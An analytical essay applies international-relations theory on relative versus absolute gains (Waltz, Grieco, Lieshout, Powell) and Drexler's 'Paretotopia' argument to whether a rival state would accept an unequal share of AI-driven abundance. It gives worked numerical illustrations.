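# Relative gains and AI abundance: judging whether a rival state would accept its share

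## The claim that states judge gains by comparison

States sometimes turn down offers that would have made them richer. One explanation, which scholars of international relations call the relative-gains problem, is that the same offer would have made another state richer still, and the refusing state feared the other's gain more than it wanted its own. Suppose AI multiplies the world's output, and the leading country offers a rival a share large enough to make it far richer than it has ever been. Much of the theory of international politics implies that the rival might still refuse.

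### What the words mean

An *absolute gain* is how much better off a deal makes a state. A *relative gain* is that state's gain minus another state's gain. If a trade treaty adds 10 billion dollars a year to one country's income and 25 billion to its neighbour's, the first country has an absolute gain of 10 billion and a relative gain of minus 15 billion. The dispute is over which kind of gain governments act on.

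Economists would call this treaty a *Pareto improvement*, a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off in absolute terms. Because only absolute gains count, a treaty that gave the first country one dollar and its neighbour 25 billion would also qualify, though a government could plausibly hesitate to sign it.

In this literature, *anarchy* means the absence of any authority above states that could protect them or enforce their agreements. It doesn't mean disorder, as it often does in everyday use. A company can ask a court to enforce a contract that its supplier has broken, but a state whose treaty partner breaks a treaty can only protest, retaliate or fight.

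### Waltz's question

The modern form of the argument comes from Kenneth Waltz, the American political scientist whose *Theory of International Politics* (1979) founded neorealism, the theory that anarchy makes states guard their position relative to others. According to *Reckless States and Realism* (2019), Waltz assumed that states are the main actors and have no higher authority over them, and that their primary motive is to survive. He deduced that states will care a great deal about the balance of power and want to be somewhat stronger than their potential rivals.

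The same reasoning applies to trade and technology. A state that must protect itself needs enough strength to hold off potential attackers, so its safety depends on how its strength compares with theirs. Wealth affects that comparison because a government can spend a surplus on schools and hospitals or on weapons, as Game Theory 101's *The Relative Gains Problem* explains. A treaty that enriches both sides unevenly can therefore leave one of them richer but less safe. Waltz concluded that when insecure states see a chance of mutual gain, they have to ask "Who will gain more?" In his example, a gain is split two to one, and the state with the larger share might use it to damage or destroy the other.

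This can happen even when neither state is hostile. Waltz thought uncertainty about the other's future intentions was enough. That makes the argument harder to answer by pointing to goodwill, since even a sincere promise from today's government gives the weaker state little evidence of what the next one will intend.

### The institutionalist answer

In the 1980s a group of scholars accepted anarchy and self-interest as starting points but denied that they led to such gloomy results. Their theory, neoliberal institutionalism, is that states pursue absolute gains and that institutions help them cooperate by exposing and punishing cheating. Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane were its best-known advocates. They thought the main obstacle to a good deal was the fear that the other side would take the benefits and break its promises.

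They modelled this fear with the *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer joint cooperation to joint defection. The usual story has two prisoners who can each stay silent (cooperate) or inform on the other (defect). The blog post *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* gives typical payoffs, which one can read as years in prison with a minus sign, the first prisoner's result coming first:

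| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First cooperates** | −1, −1 | −10, 0 |
| **First defects** | 0, −10 | −5, −5 |

If the second prisoner stays silent, the first serves no time by informing and one year by staying silent. If the second informs, the first serves five years by informing and ten by staying silent. Informing is better in both cases, and the second prisoner reasons the same way, so both inform and serve five years each. Had both stayed silent, they would have served one. Two states that have agreed to cut tariffs or limit missiles face the same temptation to break the agreement if neither can see what the other is doing.

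Repetition can change this. Suppose the same two players meet again and again, and each cooperates until the other defects, then always defects. A player who cheats today serves one year less now but four years more in every later round. Let *w* be how much a player values the next round compared with the present one. The later losses are then worth 4*w*/(1 − *w*) today, and cheating brings no net gain once *w* reaches one fifth. So a player needs to care only moderately about the future to keep cooperating. This result depends on an open-ended future. If both players know which round is the last, neither has a reason to cooperate in it. Defecting in the round before it then can't be punished, so neither has a reason to cooperate there either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

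Institutions provide inspectors who make cheating visible, rules that define it, and regular meetings that make a next round likely. Axelrod and Keohane wrote that international regimes (standing sets of rules and bodies for a field such as trade) "link the future with the present". If they are right, anyone who wants a rival to accept a share should work on verification and penalties for non-delivery.

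The model leaves out the possibility that a single defection eliminates the other player, which matters a good deal between armed rivals. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* observes that in this case nobody is left to punish the defection, and the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. Fearon (2018), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, uses a different model, in which two states choose how much to arm and whether to attack.

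### Grieco's reply

In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), Joseph Grieco, a political scientist at Duke University, argued that the institutionalists had solved the problem of cheating but overlooked the problem of unequal gains. He agreed that cheating is a real worry. But even if inspections were perfect and both sides were certain to deliver, he argued, a state may still decline a bargain that would put its partner ahead, because reliable compliance makes that outcome more certain.

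His claim applies to states already in an agreement as well as those deciding whether to join. *Neo-institutional realism* (Lieshout 1992) quotes him as saying that a state that expects its partners to gain relatively more "will decline to join, will leave, or will sharply limit its commitment", even if it forgoes large absolute gains. On this view, a negotiator should worry about the tenth year of an agreement as much as about the signing.

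Grieco called states "defensive positionalists", by which he meant that they try to stop others from improving their relative capabilities. He set this against two readings of realism that were current at the time. Oran Young took realists to believe that states seek the highest possible rank, and Joanne Gowa suggested that a state might get satisfaction from widening the gap in its own favour. Grieco accepted that some states behave like this, but the motive he attributed to all of them was the fear that a gap would open in someone else's favour. A defensive state could therefore accept an even split, whereas a state that must come first can accept only deals that favour it.

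Grieco's institutionalist opponents had already accepted that relative gains matter in some cases. Keohane thought they could hinder cooperation where states pursue "positional goods" such as status, and Charles Lipson expected states to be sensitive to them in security relationships. Grieco wanted to show that the concern also affects trade among rich allies, which he regarded as the hard test of his theory. He suggested that the hard test for the institutionalists would be military dealings between East and West. Two rivals dividing the proceeds of a technology with military uses are much closer to that second case, so one can reject Grieco's broad claim about allies and trade and still expect a rival to look hard at who gains more from AI. Neither side's general position settles whether this concern would outweigh a very large absolute gain.

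### Objections to the claim

Grieco's rule compares one state's gain with the other's and, on Lieshout's reading, leaves out what happens if there is no deal. A state may hate that an ally will gain far more from an alliance than it does and still join, because the alternative is destruction by a common enemy. A state may also refuse a deal that favours it over its partner if it is better off with things as they are. This seems plainly right, and it means that no one can judge an offer without first describing the *no-deal outcome*, which is what each state expects to have if it refuses.

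A second complaint is that anarchy, the absence of any authority above states, is constant, so it can't by itself explain why states have sometimes signed unequal treaties and sometimes refused them. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* makes this objection to the realists and credits Robert Powell, a political scientist at Berkeley, with a solution, which is to treat concern about relative gains as an effect of a state's security situation and then explain why that concern is strong in some places and weak in others. The post is sharply dismissive of the old debate, but this part is constructive because it turns a quarrel about the nature of states into a question an analyst can investigate.

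The same post reports a more radical view, from the political scientist R. Harrison Wagner, that all gains are relative because states bargain over things they must divide, and more for one means less for the other. By that reasoning, India suffered a relative loss when it confirmed the existing border with China in 1993, because it got less than it wanted. But this sense of "relative" compares what India got with what it wanted, whereas Waltz and Grieco compare one state's gain with another's. And where a deal creates the wealth that the parties then divide, refusing it reduces the total. A state may hold out for a larger share without caring how its rival fares.

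### Three reasons to care about position

The word "position" covers at least three concerns, and they call for different remedies.

The most familiar reason to compare gains is future force: the richer partner may one day buy the weapons to attack or to make a threat that nobody can ignore. Another is future bargaining leverage. If two economies become entangled and one could manage much more easily without the other, it can extract concessions by threatening to cut ties. The Open University's *Relative gains*, a course page on China and the United States, gives the example of oil, where each country fears that depending on outside supplies would let others exploit it. A third reason is status, the wish to rank high for its own sake.

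Grieco's argument rests on the first two. He explicitly rejected the reading that based it on status. In a published exchange with Powell and Snidal, *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993), he complained that Powell's model, though useful, left out other important sources of sensitivity to relative gains.

Distinguishing these three concerns helps in interpreting a government's behaviour. A state that fears attack might accept an unequal deal if the other side's extra wealth came in a form that could not be turned into weapons. That would do little to reassure a state that fears dependence, which would want supplies that nobody could cut off, or some leverage over the other party. A government that cares about its rank might refuse both arrangements, even from a partner that could never hurt it.

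### An offer of AI abundance

"AI abundance" here means a very large increase in output that AI brings about. A share of it could be money, paid once or every year, or goods such as medicines or energy that AI-run industry produces at a fraction of today's cost. The leading state could also give access to its AI models over a network, hand over computing power (the specialised chips and data centres that train and run such models), or offer a vote on how the most capable systems are developed and used.

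These forms of share differ in the power they give the recipient. A state can spend money on missiles, but cheap medicine is hard to turn into a weapon. Access to a model over a network makes the recipient more capable only for as long as the provider leaves it on, which again raises the worry about leverage. Chips on the recipient's own soil are harder to take away. A vote may add nothing to national income and still matter more than the rest if it lets the weaker state block uses of AI that threaten it.

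It helps to start by ignoring the differences and counting everything in one unit. Suppose two states, A and B, each hold 50 units of wealth, and AI can raise the total from 100 to 1,000. A is offered a deal that would leave it with 300 and B with 700. If A refuses, both stay at 50. These numbers are only illustrative.

| | No deal | Deal | Absolute gain | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **State A** | 50 | 300 | 250 | −400 |
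| **State B** | 50 | 700 | 650 | +400 |

A would be six times as rich as before, but its share of the total would fall from 50% to 30%. B would gain 2.6 times as much as A, a wider split than the two-to-one ratio that worried Waltz. An institutionalist would advise A to sign once it is sure B will deliver. On Grieco's view, A might refuse even if it trusted B completely, giving up 250 units to deny B 650.

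The assumption that A's refusal holds B down to 50 is strong, because it gives A a veto over B's growth that a real state in A's place would probably lack. It is useful because it isolates the motive. If A refuses under these terms, it gives up a large gain to keep B level with it.

To predict A's answer in a real case, an analyst would have to work through these questions:

1. How large is the gap in gains, and how much weight does A put on it? Grieco proposed a formula for this.
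2. Does it help that the total is ten times larger, as the technologist Eric Drexler hopes, or does the gap simply grow with it?
3. How many other states' positions matter to A? Duncan Snidal, a political scientist at Chicago, replied to Grieco that relative gains count for less as the number of states rises.
4. What could B do with its lead? Powell's reply was that the answer depends on whether B could profitably use force.
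5. How have governments and ordinary citizens behaved when they faced unequal gains?
6. What would AI on this scale change about the earlier answers?
7. If A does refuse, is the reason B's larger gain, or something else, such as distrust of B or a hope of better terms?
8. Which offer, made of which goods and with what safeguards, could A accept?

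## Put the offer into numbers

Knowing that a state dislikes falling behind does not tell an analyst how much it would give up to avoid it. Grieco put that price into a formula for a state's *utility*, the value it places on an outcome:

U = V − k(W − V)

*V* is the state's own gain from the deal and *W* is its partner's, so *W* − *V* is the gap between them. The *sensitivity coefficient*, *k*, is the weight the state puts on that gap. Knowt's *Anarchy and Cooperation Among Nations*, a set of study notes on Grieco's 1990 book, gives the formula in this form, with *k* above zero.

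If *k* is zero, the second term vanishes and the state cares only about its own gain, as the institutionalists described. At *k* = 1, a one-unit gap cancels out one unit of the state's own gain. When *k* is very large, the state's own gain hardly counts, and it turns down almost any deal that leaves it behind. Rearranging the formula gives U = (1 + *k*)V − *k*W, so a state will accept a partner gaining at most (1 + *k*)/*k* times as much as it does. At *k* = 1 this ratio is two, so a state offered Waltz's two-to-one split would be indifferent between signing and refusing.

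Lieshout complains that Grieco never explained how the formula turns into a decision. He assumes that a state accepts if U is above zero, refuses if U is below zero and chooses at random if U is exactly zero. This rule works for states A and B because refusal leaves both with no gain, so their utility is zero. If refusal would start a race in which B grew anyway, A would have to compare the offer with the likely result of the race.

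### The point at which A refuses

Under the offer, A gains 250 and B gains 650. (The calculations for A and B are illustrations and do not come from Grieco.) A's utility is therefore 250 − 400*k*, which is positive as long as *k* is below 0.625 (250/400). At *k* = 0.5 the offer is worth 50 to A, the same as a deal that gave each state 50. At *k* = 1 it is worth −150, so A refuses.

Above 0.625, A prefers joint refusal to joint cooperation. According to Knowt, Grieco calls this situation "Amended Deadlock". The institutionalists' remedies don't help here, because A does not want the bargain even if B honors it.

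It is also possible to work backwards from *k* to the smallest share that A would take. Let G be the total gain and *s* the fraction of it that goes to A. Then V = *s*G, W = (1 − *s*)G, and the gap is (1 − 2*s*)G. A accepts when

*s*G ≥ *k*(1 − 2*s*)G

G cancels, so the size of the total has no effect on the answer, and the rest rearranges to

*s* ≥ *k*/(1 + 2*k*)

The total gain in the example is 900, which gives these minimum terms:

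| *k* | Smallest fraction A accepts | Smallest gain | What A then holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 50 |
| 0.25 | 16.7% | 150 | 200 |
| 0.625 | 27.8% | 250 | 300 |
| 1 | 33.3% | 300 | 350 |
| 2 | 40.0% | 360 | 410 |
| 10 | 47.6% | 429 | 479 |

The fraction stays below one half however large *k* becomes. An equal split leaves no gap, so *k* multiplies zero and each state keeps the full value of its own gain. If both have a *k* of 1, each needs at least a third, so any split that gives A between one third and two thirds of the gain is acceptable to both. Higher coefficients narrow this range, but it always includes the equal split. A negotiator who learns that a rival cares about relative gains can therefore infer that it wants a balanced split. B's dislike of gaps gives it no reason to reject an equal split, though it might do so for some other reason, perhaps because it thinks it can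 have the wealth without A's consent.

Lieshout proposed a version of the formula that makes the limiting case easier to see. He gives a state's own gain a weight of λ and the gap a weight of 1 − λ. This is equivalent to Grieco's formula with *k* = (1 − λ)/λ, so A's threshold of *k* = 0.625 becomes a λ of about 0.62. Setting λ to zero describes a state that cares only about the gap, which no finite *k* can do. Even that state has no objection to an equal split, though it has no reason to want one either.

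### Fear of falling behind and desire for a lead

Grieco's formula does not quite fit his description of states as "defensive positionalists", which fear falling behind. In the passage Lieshout quotes, a gap in the state's favour adds to its utility and, "more importantly", a gap in the partner's favour reduces it. But the formula gives both kinds of gap the same weight, *k*.

Suppose A can choose between a deal in which each state gains 450 and one in which A gains 430 and B gains 200. Taken literally, the formula makes A prefer the second deal once *k* exceeds 20/230, or about 0.09. A would be giving up 20 units to reduce B's gain by 250, although B would not overtake it under either deal. A purely defensive state would take the 450. The simplest fix is to count only unfavourable gaps, so that U = V − *k*(W − V) when the partner gains more and U = V when it does not. The refusal threshold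 and the minimum fractions do not change, because they concern deals that leave A behind.

Some realists, known as "offensive" realists, think that states seek a lead. Rudloff (2013) quotes the best known of them, John Mearsheimer, as arguing that states maximise their relative power because this is the best way to be secure. According to Fiammenghi, in *The Security Curve and the Structure of International Politics*, defensive realists reply that most states are reasonably secure most of the time, and that expanding their power is often futile or makes them less safe. The disagreement matters a great deal for bargaining, because two states that each insist on the larger gain cannot agree on any division. An analyst who mistakes a lead-seeker for a defensive state will keep improving an offer that has no chance of being accepted.

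The two types also differ in how tempted they are to cheat. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a lone defector finishes ten ahead of the other player. If both players value a lead as the literal formula implies, this adds 10*k* to the defector's payoff, so defecting today is worth 1 + 10*k* more than cooperating, while the loss in each later round is still 4. Cooperation lasts only if the weight on the next round, *w*, is at least (1 + 10*k*)/(5 + 10*k*). This minimum is one fifth at *k* = 0, as in the institutionalists' model, and 73% at *k* = 1. For a state that gains nothing from being ahead, it stays at one fifth, although being cheated would hurt that state more.

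An analyst can look for evidence of which type a government is, especially cases where it was already doing better than its partner and still gave something up to hold the partner back.

### What raises and lowers k

Grieco expected a state's *k* to vary with the partner, the subject of the deal and whether the state's own power was rising or falling.

Past enmity raises *k* and past alliance lowers it. Knowt records that *k* is lower among long-term allies who face a common enemy. This makes sense because an ally's extra strength is partly available for one's own defence. In 1988 Grieco wrote that *k* is always above zero, even between allies. Lieshout points out that by 1990 he had limited the claim to "virtually all" relationships, with an exception for allies facing "clear, immediate threats". One could go further and argue that an ally's gain has a positive value in wartime, which would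 make *k* negative. With *k* = −0.2, the formula becomes 0.8V + 0.2W.

*k* also rises when the partner can easily turn its gains into military capability. This idea long predates Grieco. Lieshout quotes the eighteenth-century economist Adam Smith, who wrote that a neighbouring nation's wealth, "though dangerous in war and politics, is certainly advantageous in trade". Smith wanted free trade in general but exempted industries that the country needed for its defence, so a state following his advice would have a low *k* for wine and a high one for gunpowder.

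Grieco added that *k* should be higher where strength gained in one field carries over to others. A country that dominates shipping can also move troops and threaten to stop other countries' trade, but dominating fishing gives it little influence elsewhere. So two deals with the same gap in money may have very different values of *k*.

Finally, Grieco expected a state in relative decline to have a higher *k* than a rising one. A rising state can regard today's gap as temporary, while a declining state has less margin to lose and has to assume that it will face the next dispute from a worse position. So if a deal puts a state into relative decline, that state's *k* may be higher when the parties come to renew the deal than when they signed it.

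Lieshout suggests that *k* also depends on the difference in power between the two states. When one is far stronger, it has little to fear from a small addition to the other's strength, and the weaker state is reluctant to pick a fight. When they are nearly equal, either may see any addition to the other's strength as a threat. On this account, A and B, with 50 units each, are about as sensitive as two states can be. Lieshout also expects *k* to be higher between neighbours than between distant states, and higher when the future is hard to predict.

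There is less agreement about weak states. Snidal thought it plausible that concern about relative gains is greatest between rough equals, but in a 1991 article he used the simpler assumption that the smaller state of any pair worries more. He suggested that the larger state could win it over by offering it more than an equal share. The two assumptions lead to opposite advice about a rival that has already fallen far behind.

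Lieshout also suggests that successful cooperation lowers *k*, because a state that specialises in what it does best has more invested in the arrangement and comes to care more about its own payoff than about the gap. This may be so, but he grants that specialisation also makes states more vulnerable to one another, which is one reason they watch the gap. It would be unwise to count on *k* falling after the signing.

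### Can k explain anything at all?

The most serious objection to the formula is that an analyst can choose *k* after seeing A's decision. The analyst can infer a *k* above 0.625 if A refuses the 250 and below 0.625 if A accepts, so neither decision tests the theory. Nobody can observe *k* directly, and Lieshout concedes the general problem when he describes utilities as postulated, with no empirical content of their own.

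Lieshout's specific criticism of Grieco is that the formula contradicts the rule it is supposed to express. Under Grieco's 1988 rule, a state refuses if its partner gains more. Lieshout imagines a state that expects to gain 25 while its partner gains 60, so it should refuse. But with *k* at 0.7, the formula gives 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, which is above zero, so the state cooperates. The same contradiction arises with small gaps, since under the formula a state that trails by a single unit will nearly always cooperate. Lieshout concludes that the formula does not adequately represent realist utility.

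The arithmetic is right, but the contradiction counts more against the rule than against the formula. The formula becomes the rule when *k* is infinitely large, and there is no good reason to think states are that extreme. Grieco seems to have moved away from the rule too. In his 1990 book, the state refuses if gaps "substantially favor partners", which is close to what the formula implies.

Grieco's defence against the charge of fitting *k* afterwards is that he named the conditions that would raise or lower it. Before the talks begin, an analyst can check whether the two states are old enemies, whether the goods have military uses and whether either state is in decline. An analyst who uses those facts to rate *k* "high" or "low" has made a prediction that can fail.

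This is a fair answer, but the conditions indicate only whether *k* should be higher or lower, and they can conflict, as when an old ally is in steep decline. They can support a claim such as "A will resist this gap more in satellites than in medicine", but not a specific value such as 0.7 for A's *k*.

Past decisions can narrow the estimate of *k*. Suppose a country signed a trade treaty worth 10 billion dollars a year to itself and 25 billion to its neighbour. Its *k* for that neighbour, on trade, was then no higher than 10/15, or about 0.67. Now suppose it later refuses a similar treaty worth 10 billion to itself and 20 billion to the neighbour. Under the formula, it should accept that treaty at any *k* below 1. If nothing else about the two countries or the goods has changed, either the formula is wrong or the country refused for a reason unrelated to the gap. Enough such cases would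 count against the theory. In the meantime, it is better to ask whether A's *k* is likely to be above 0.625 than to claim an exact value.

### Mistakes in estimating A's answer

The formula compares gains, but it is easy to enter holdings by mistake. Suppose A starts with 50 and B with 150, and a deal raises them to 300 and 400. B ends up with 100 more than A, but each gains 250, so under the formula, A has no reason to object. If A instead starts with 150 and B with 50, and both end with 400, their holdings are equal, but A has lost a lead of 100 and would refuse if *k* is above 2.5.

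It is easy to make the same mistake with the minimum fraction. In the original example, a state with *k* = 1 needs a third of the 900 gained. If a negotiator offered it a third of the 1,000 that exists after the deal, it would end up with 333, a gain of only 283 against B's 617. Its utility would be −50, so it would refuse an offer that the negotiator believed met its terms.

Taking a government's speeches as evidence of *k* is riskier, because a government that expects to bargain has a motive to exaggerate. If A's true *k* is 0.5, it will settle for a gain of 225. If it can persuade B that its *k* is 2, B will think it needs at least 360, and A may get up to 135 units more than it needed. Governments can also understate their concern, perhaps to avoid alarming an ally. The deals a government has signed or refused, and what it has given up to keep a partner from pulling ahead, are better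 evidence.

The last mistake is to use the same *k* for every issue. The European Community, for instance, cooperated readily on some of the trade codes from the Tokyo Round of the 1970s and resisted others. A large offer usually bundles several kinds of goods, and a *k* estimated from one kind can be wrong for the whole. Suppose A's gain of 250 consists of 200 in consumer goods and 50 in computing power, while B gains 350 and 300. An analyst who had watched A in ordinary trade talks might use a *k* of 0.5 for everything, calculate that the offer is worth 50 to A, and predict that A will accept. But if A's *k* is 0.2 for consumer goods and 1 for computing power, the consumer goods are worth 170 to A and the computing power −200. The whole package is then worth −30, and A refuses.

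## Test whether a larger total changes the answer

Under Grieco's formula, the size of the total makes no difference once the parties have settled what fraction each will get. But Eric Drexler argued in a 2018 talk in London, and again in his 2024 essay *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, that if AI multiplies the world's resources by enough, nobody will have much reason to fight over the division. "Paretotopia" is his word for the range of outcomes in which all parties make very large gains. If he is right, A might refuse 300 only because 300 is too little, and a big enough expansion would solve the problem.

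### From a fixed total to a thousandfold rise

Drexler starts with two parties dividing a fixed quantity of resources. Each can gain only what the other loses, so their interests are directly opposed.

He then considers how much the resources are worth to their holder and assumes *logarithmic utility*, under which every doubling of wealth has the same value. Going from $100,000 to $200,000 is worth as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. A party whose holdings rise from *x* to *y* gains ln(*y*/*x*), where ln is the natural logarithm. This assumption does not reconcile the parties when the total is fixed. If A and B hold 50 units each and B seizes 40 of A's, B gains ln(90/50), or 0.59, and A loses 1.61.

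Next, the total rises by half, from 100 to 150. An even split now raises each party from 50 to 75. But a party that takes nine tenths gets 135 and leaves the other with 15, down from 50. This growth is large by ordinary standards, but Drexler thinks it still leaves strong reasons to grab most of the total.

After a thousandfold rise, even a party that gets only a tenth of the total has 10,000, which is 200 times its original holding. An even split gives each party 50,000, worth ln 1,000, or 6.9. Taking nine tenths is worth 7.5. (Drexler makes the comparison with diagrams, so the figures here are illustrations of his reasoning.)

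| New total | Value of taking half | Value of taking nine tenths | Value to the party that gets one tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.59 | −1.61 |
| 150 | 0.41 | 0.99 | −1.20 |
| 1,000 | 2.30 | 2.89 | 0.69 |
| 100,000 | 6.91 | 7.50 | 5.30 |

The extra value from grabbing is 0.59 in every row. A state with strictly logarithmic utility would therefore want the larger share just as much after a thousandfold rise as before it, which is a problem for Drexler's claim that the difference becomes relatively small. In a footnote, he responds that most people would be far keener to double their present wealth than to double an enormous windfall, so he judges the outcomes from where the parties stand before the growth. This is psychologically plausible, but it departs from the formula behind his diagrams.

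His point about risk holds up better because it works with the unmodified logarithm. A party that tries to take nine tenths may provoke a conflict and lose what it would have gained by sharing. If a failed grab leaves it with its original 50 and the total is 150, trying to grab beats an even split only when the chance of success is above 41% (0.41/0.99, the ratio of the logarithmic gains). With a total of 1,000 the chance must be above 80%, and with 100,000 above 92%. If failure means a ruinous war, the chance must be higher still. A party that valued every unit equally would need only a 56% chance at 100,000, so diminishing value accounts for much of the restraint.

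This is mainly advice for B. With a total of 1,000, moving from the 300/700 offer to an even split would lower the deal's value to B from 2.64 to 2.30, or about 13%, and raise its value to A from 1.79 to 2.30. If B's negotiator accepts Drexler's premises, B should concede a lot before risking a refusal. But whether A will refuse the 300 depends on how A regards B's 700, which the model does not yet include.

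The argument also depends on a single decision covering the whole expansion. Drexler puts typical world growth at about 3.5% a year. At that rate the total takes about 12 years to rise by half and 200 years to rise a thousandfold, which is further ahead than any government plans. He thinks AI could bring a thousandfold rise within the period that one decision covers. If the growth came as ten successive doublings, with a new bargain at each, much of the temptation to grab would return. A state that looked only at the next doubling would try to grab if its chance of success were better than 54%. Expecting the later doublings would restrain it only if grabbing now put them at risk.

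### Put the rival's gain back in

Drexler acknowledges that a model of resources leaves things out. He accepts that a desire for relative status can keep parties from agreeing, though he thinks abundance would soften it. In the talk, he imagined billionaires who remain the richest and build starships, while the world's poorest have only orbital spacecraft. He is less comfortable about power over others, which *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* calls "problematic" and connects with the security of unequal parties. He concludes that defence can be stable even when resources are unequal, but leaves the argument for another occasion.

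One can find out how much these caveats matter by adding Grieco's relative term to the model. Let A get 30% of the total and B 70%, as before, and let the total grow. The result depends on what A compares. (These calculations are again illustrations.)

Suppose A compares *differences in resources*. With a total of 1,000, its refusal threshold is a *k* of 0.625, as before. With a total of 100,000, A gains 29,950 and trails by 40,000, so the threshold rises slightly to 0.749, because the 50 that A already had is now negligible compared with its 30% share. The threshold never passes 0.75, however large the total.

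If A instead compares *logarithmic gains*, a total of 1,000 gives A a gain of 1.79 and B a gain of 2.64. The gap is 0.85, so A refuses only if *k* is above 2.11. With a total of 100,000, A's gain is 6.40 and B's is 7.24. The gap stays at 0.85 because B still has seven thirds of A's holding. Because A's gain is larger, the threshold rises to 7.55. Even a state with a *k* of 10 would accept once the total had grown about 8,000-fold.

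Finally, suppose A cares only about its *share of world power*, which equals its share of resources. Accepting would cut that share from 50% to 30% however large the total is, so A would always refuse.

| New total | A and B hold | A refuses above this *k*, comparing differences | A refuses above this *k*, comparing logarithmic gains | A's share of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 and 700 | 0.625 | 2.11 | 50% → 30% |
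| 10,000 | 3,000 and 7,000 | 0.738 | 4.83 | 50% → 30% |
| 100,000 | 30,000 and 70,000 | 0.749 | 7.55 | 50% → 30% |

So Drexler's conclusion still holds with the relative term included if A values wealth as he does. It fails if A counts units of wealth, because tenfold growth already provides nearly all the benefit of a larger total.

An analyst can't learn from ordinary treaties whether a state compares differences or logarithmic gains. Suppose A and B hold 50 each and a trade agreement adds 0.5 to A and 1 to B. A refuses if its *k* is above 1 when it compares differences, or above 1.01 when it compares logarithmic gains. The two measures are almost the same when gains are small and the parties start equal. They differ much only when gains are enormous, and no government has a record of bargaining over gains that large. If past treaties suggest that A's *k* is about 1, an analyst could use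 that evidence to predict either that A will refuse the 300 or that it will accept.

The logarithmic version also has a consequence that is hard to believe. At a *k* of 1, A would accept 20% of the total after tenfold growth but only 2.2% after thousandfold growth, when it would hold about 2,200 units to B's 97,800. A would be 44 times richer than before, but B would have 44 times as much as A. A finance ministry might welcome this, but it is hard to imagine the defence ministry agreeing, which suggests that governments do not value every use of a rival's wealth on a logarithmic scale.

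### Which goods lose value as they accumulate

A larger total weakens A's objection only when each additional unit of what A is comparing is worth less than the last. AI-derived goods differ a lot in this respect.

Health and consumption come closest to Drexler's assumption. A cure is worth a great deal to people who have the disease, and a second cure adds little. No one in A gets sicker when B's citizens recover. Food, heating and housing are similar up to a point. Drexler adds that people can satisfy some wants completely, and that information goods such as a drug's design can serve everyone at once, so the parties need not divide them.

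Military strength is different, because a state needs it to use against others or to protect itself from them. If A and B both double their forces, neither is obviously better able to defeat the other. The total amount of territory hardly grows. Control of an institution is also limited, since each extra vote for B on a ten-member board is a vote that someone else does not have.

Economists and philosophers call things of this kind *positional goods*, though they disagree about what the term covers. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, recovers the meaning Fred Hirsch gave the term when he coined it in 1976: scarce goods whose supply is fixed or nearly fixed. Hirsch's examples include old master paintings, access to the seashore and leadership jobs. Who gets them depends on rank in something else, usually money. Tyssedal imagines ten people competing for three attractive jobs,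 which go to the three with the most education. Cutting everyone's education would not create a fourth job, and Hirsch had already pointed out that giving everyone more education wouldn't either.

Wealth can work between states the way education does. If A and B both become a thousand times richer and both want to control the same strait, there is still only one strait, and B can still outspend A for it.

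The economist Robert Frank uses "positional good" more loosely, for goods whose value depends heavily on how they compare with others of the same type. Military strength fits his definition, while a strait fits Hirsch's. The difference matters for Drexler's reply about starships, which concerns envy. Perhaps people with spacecraft would stop minding that others have better ones. But Tyssedal stresses that goods in fixed supply cause wasteful competition even among people who don't care about status, so a government free of envy could still want the strait.

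According to the abstract on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers' work, Tyssedal's later paper *The Mirage of Abundance* draws on Hirsch to argue that powerful AI will not bring social harmony by creating abundance, and that conflicts of interest and incentives to misuse the technology will persist. Hirsch's account implies that growth may even intensify some of these conflicts. As people satisfy their basic needs, they begin to want goods that growth cannot multiply, and they compete increasingly hard for them.

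Tyssedal's conclusion is about societies, but it applies fairly easily to states. It doesn't settle how hard they would compete. In his talk, Drexler suggested that fighting over resources in the South China Sea would look absurd to anyone who expected great abundance. He may well be right about the resources, because a state with cheap energy and food has less need of offshore gas and fish. But the islands would be as useful for a naval base as they are now, so that reason for the dispute would remain.

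Some goods are hard to sort into the two groups. Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift, philosophers whose definition Tyssedal criticises, count even health as partly positional, because healthy people do better when competing for jobs. Tyssedal agrees that people mainly value health for its own sake. Between states, a healthier population also supplies more workers and soldiers, though this seems a weak reason to refuse medicine. Energy is harder to classify because the same power station can heat homes or run an arms factory. B's energy may therefore worry A even when A values its own mainly for heating.

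### How much wealth can compensate for lost power

Most governments presumably care about both consumption and power. Suppose, again as an illustration, that A values its own wealth logarithmically and that each percentage point of world power it loses reduces its utility by *c*. The 30/70 split takes 20 points from A, so A accepts if its logarithmic gain is greater than 20*c*. This requires *c* to be below 0.09 if the total is 1,000, or below 0.32 if the total is 100,000.

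With greater abundance, a state that would have refused at tenfold growth might accept at thousandfold. But although the total is a hundred times larger, A will tolerate only about three and a half times as much loss per point. The diminishing value of wealth supports Drexler's argument by making B less eager to grab more, but weakens it because extra wealth compensates A poorly for lost security. If A's wants can be satisfied completely, as Drexler suggests some can, there is a limit to what A will give up for any amount of wealth. No amount would persuade a state to accept 30% if it believed that share would leave it too weak to survive.

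Offers that only add more of the same call for care. Doubling everything may well overcome A's objection to B's larger share of medicines, but if A objects to B's larger army, doubling everything makes that army larger still.

### The case for stable defence

Drexler's best reply is that B's extra resources need not threaten A. States fear each other's power partly because of the *security dilemma*, in which one side builds weapons for defence, and the other sees them as aggressive and arms itself too. Drexler argued in his talk that systems useful only for defence would let states escape this dilemma. If A could protect itself whatever B owned, it would have much less reason to worry about its share of world power, and could judge the offer mostly by how much it would help its own people.

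Drexler's later essays suggest how AI might help. *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* (2024) envisages AI that designs defensive systems and verification arrangements and lets states deploy them quickly. In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, he proposes "structured transparency", which would let rivals check what each other's weapons can and cannot do without learning their sensitive details. This would address a serious difficulty, because A could not stop worrying about B's new systems until it knew they were defensive.

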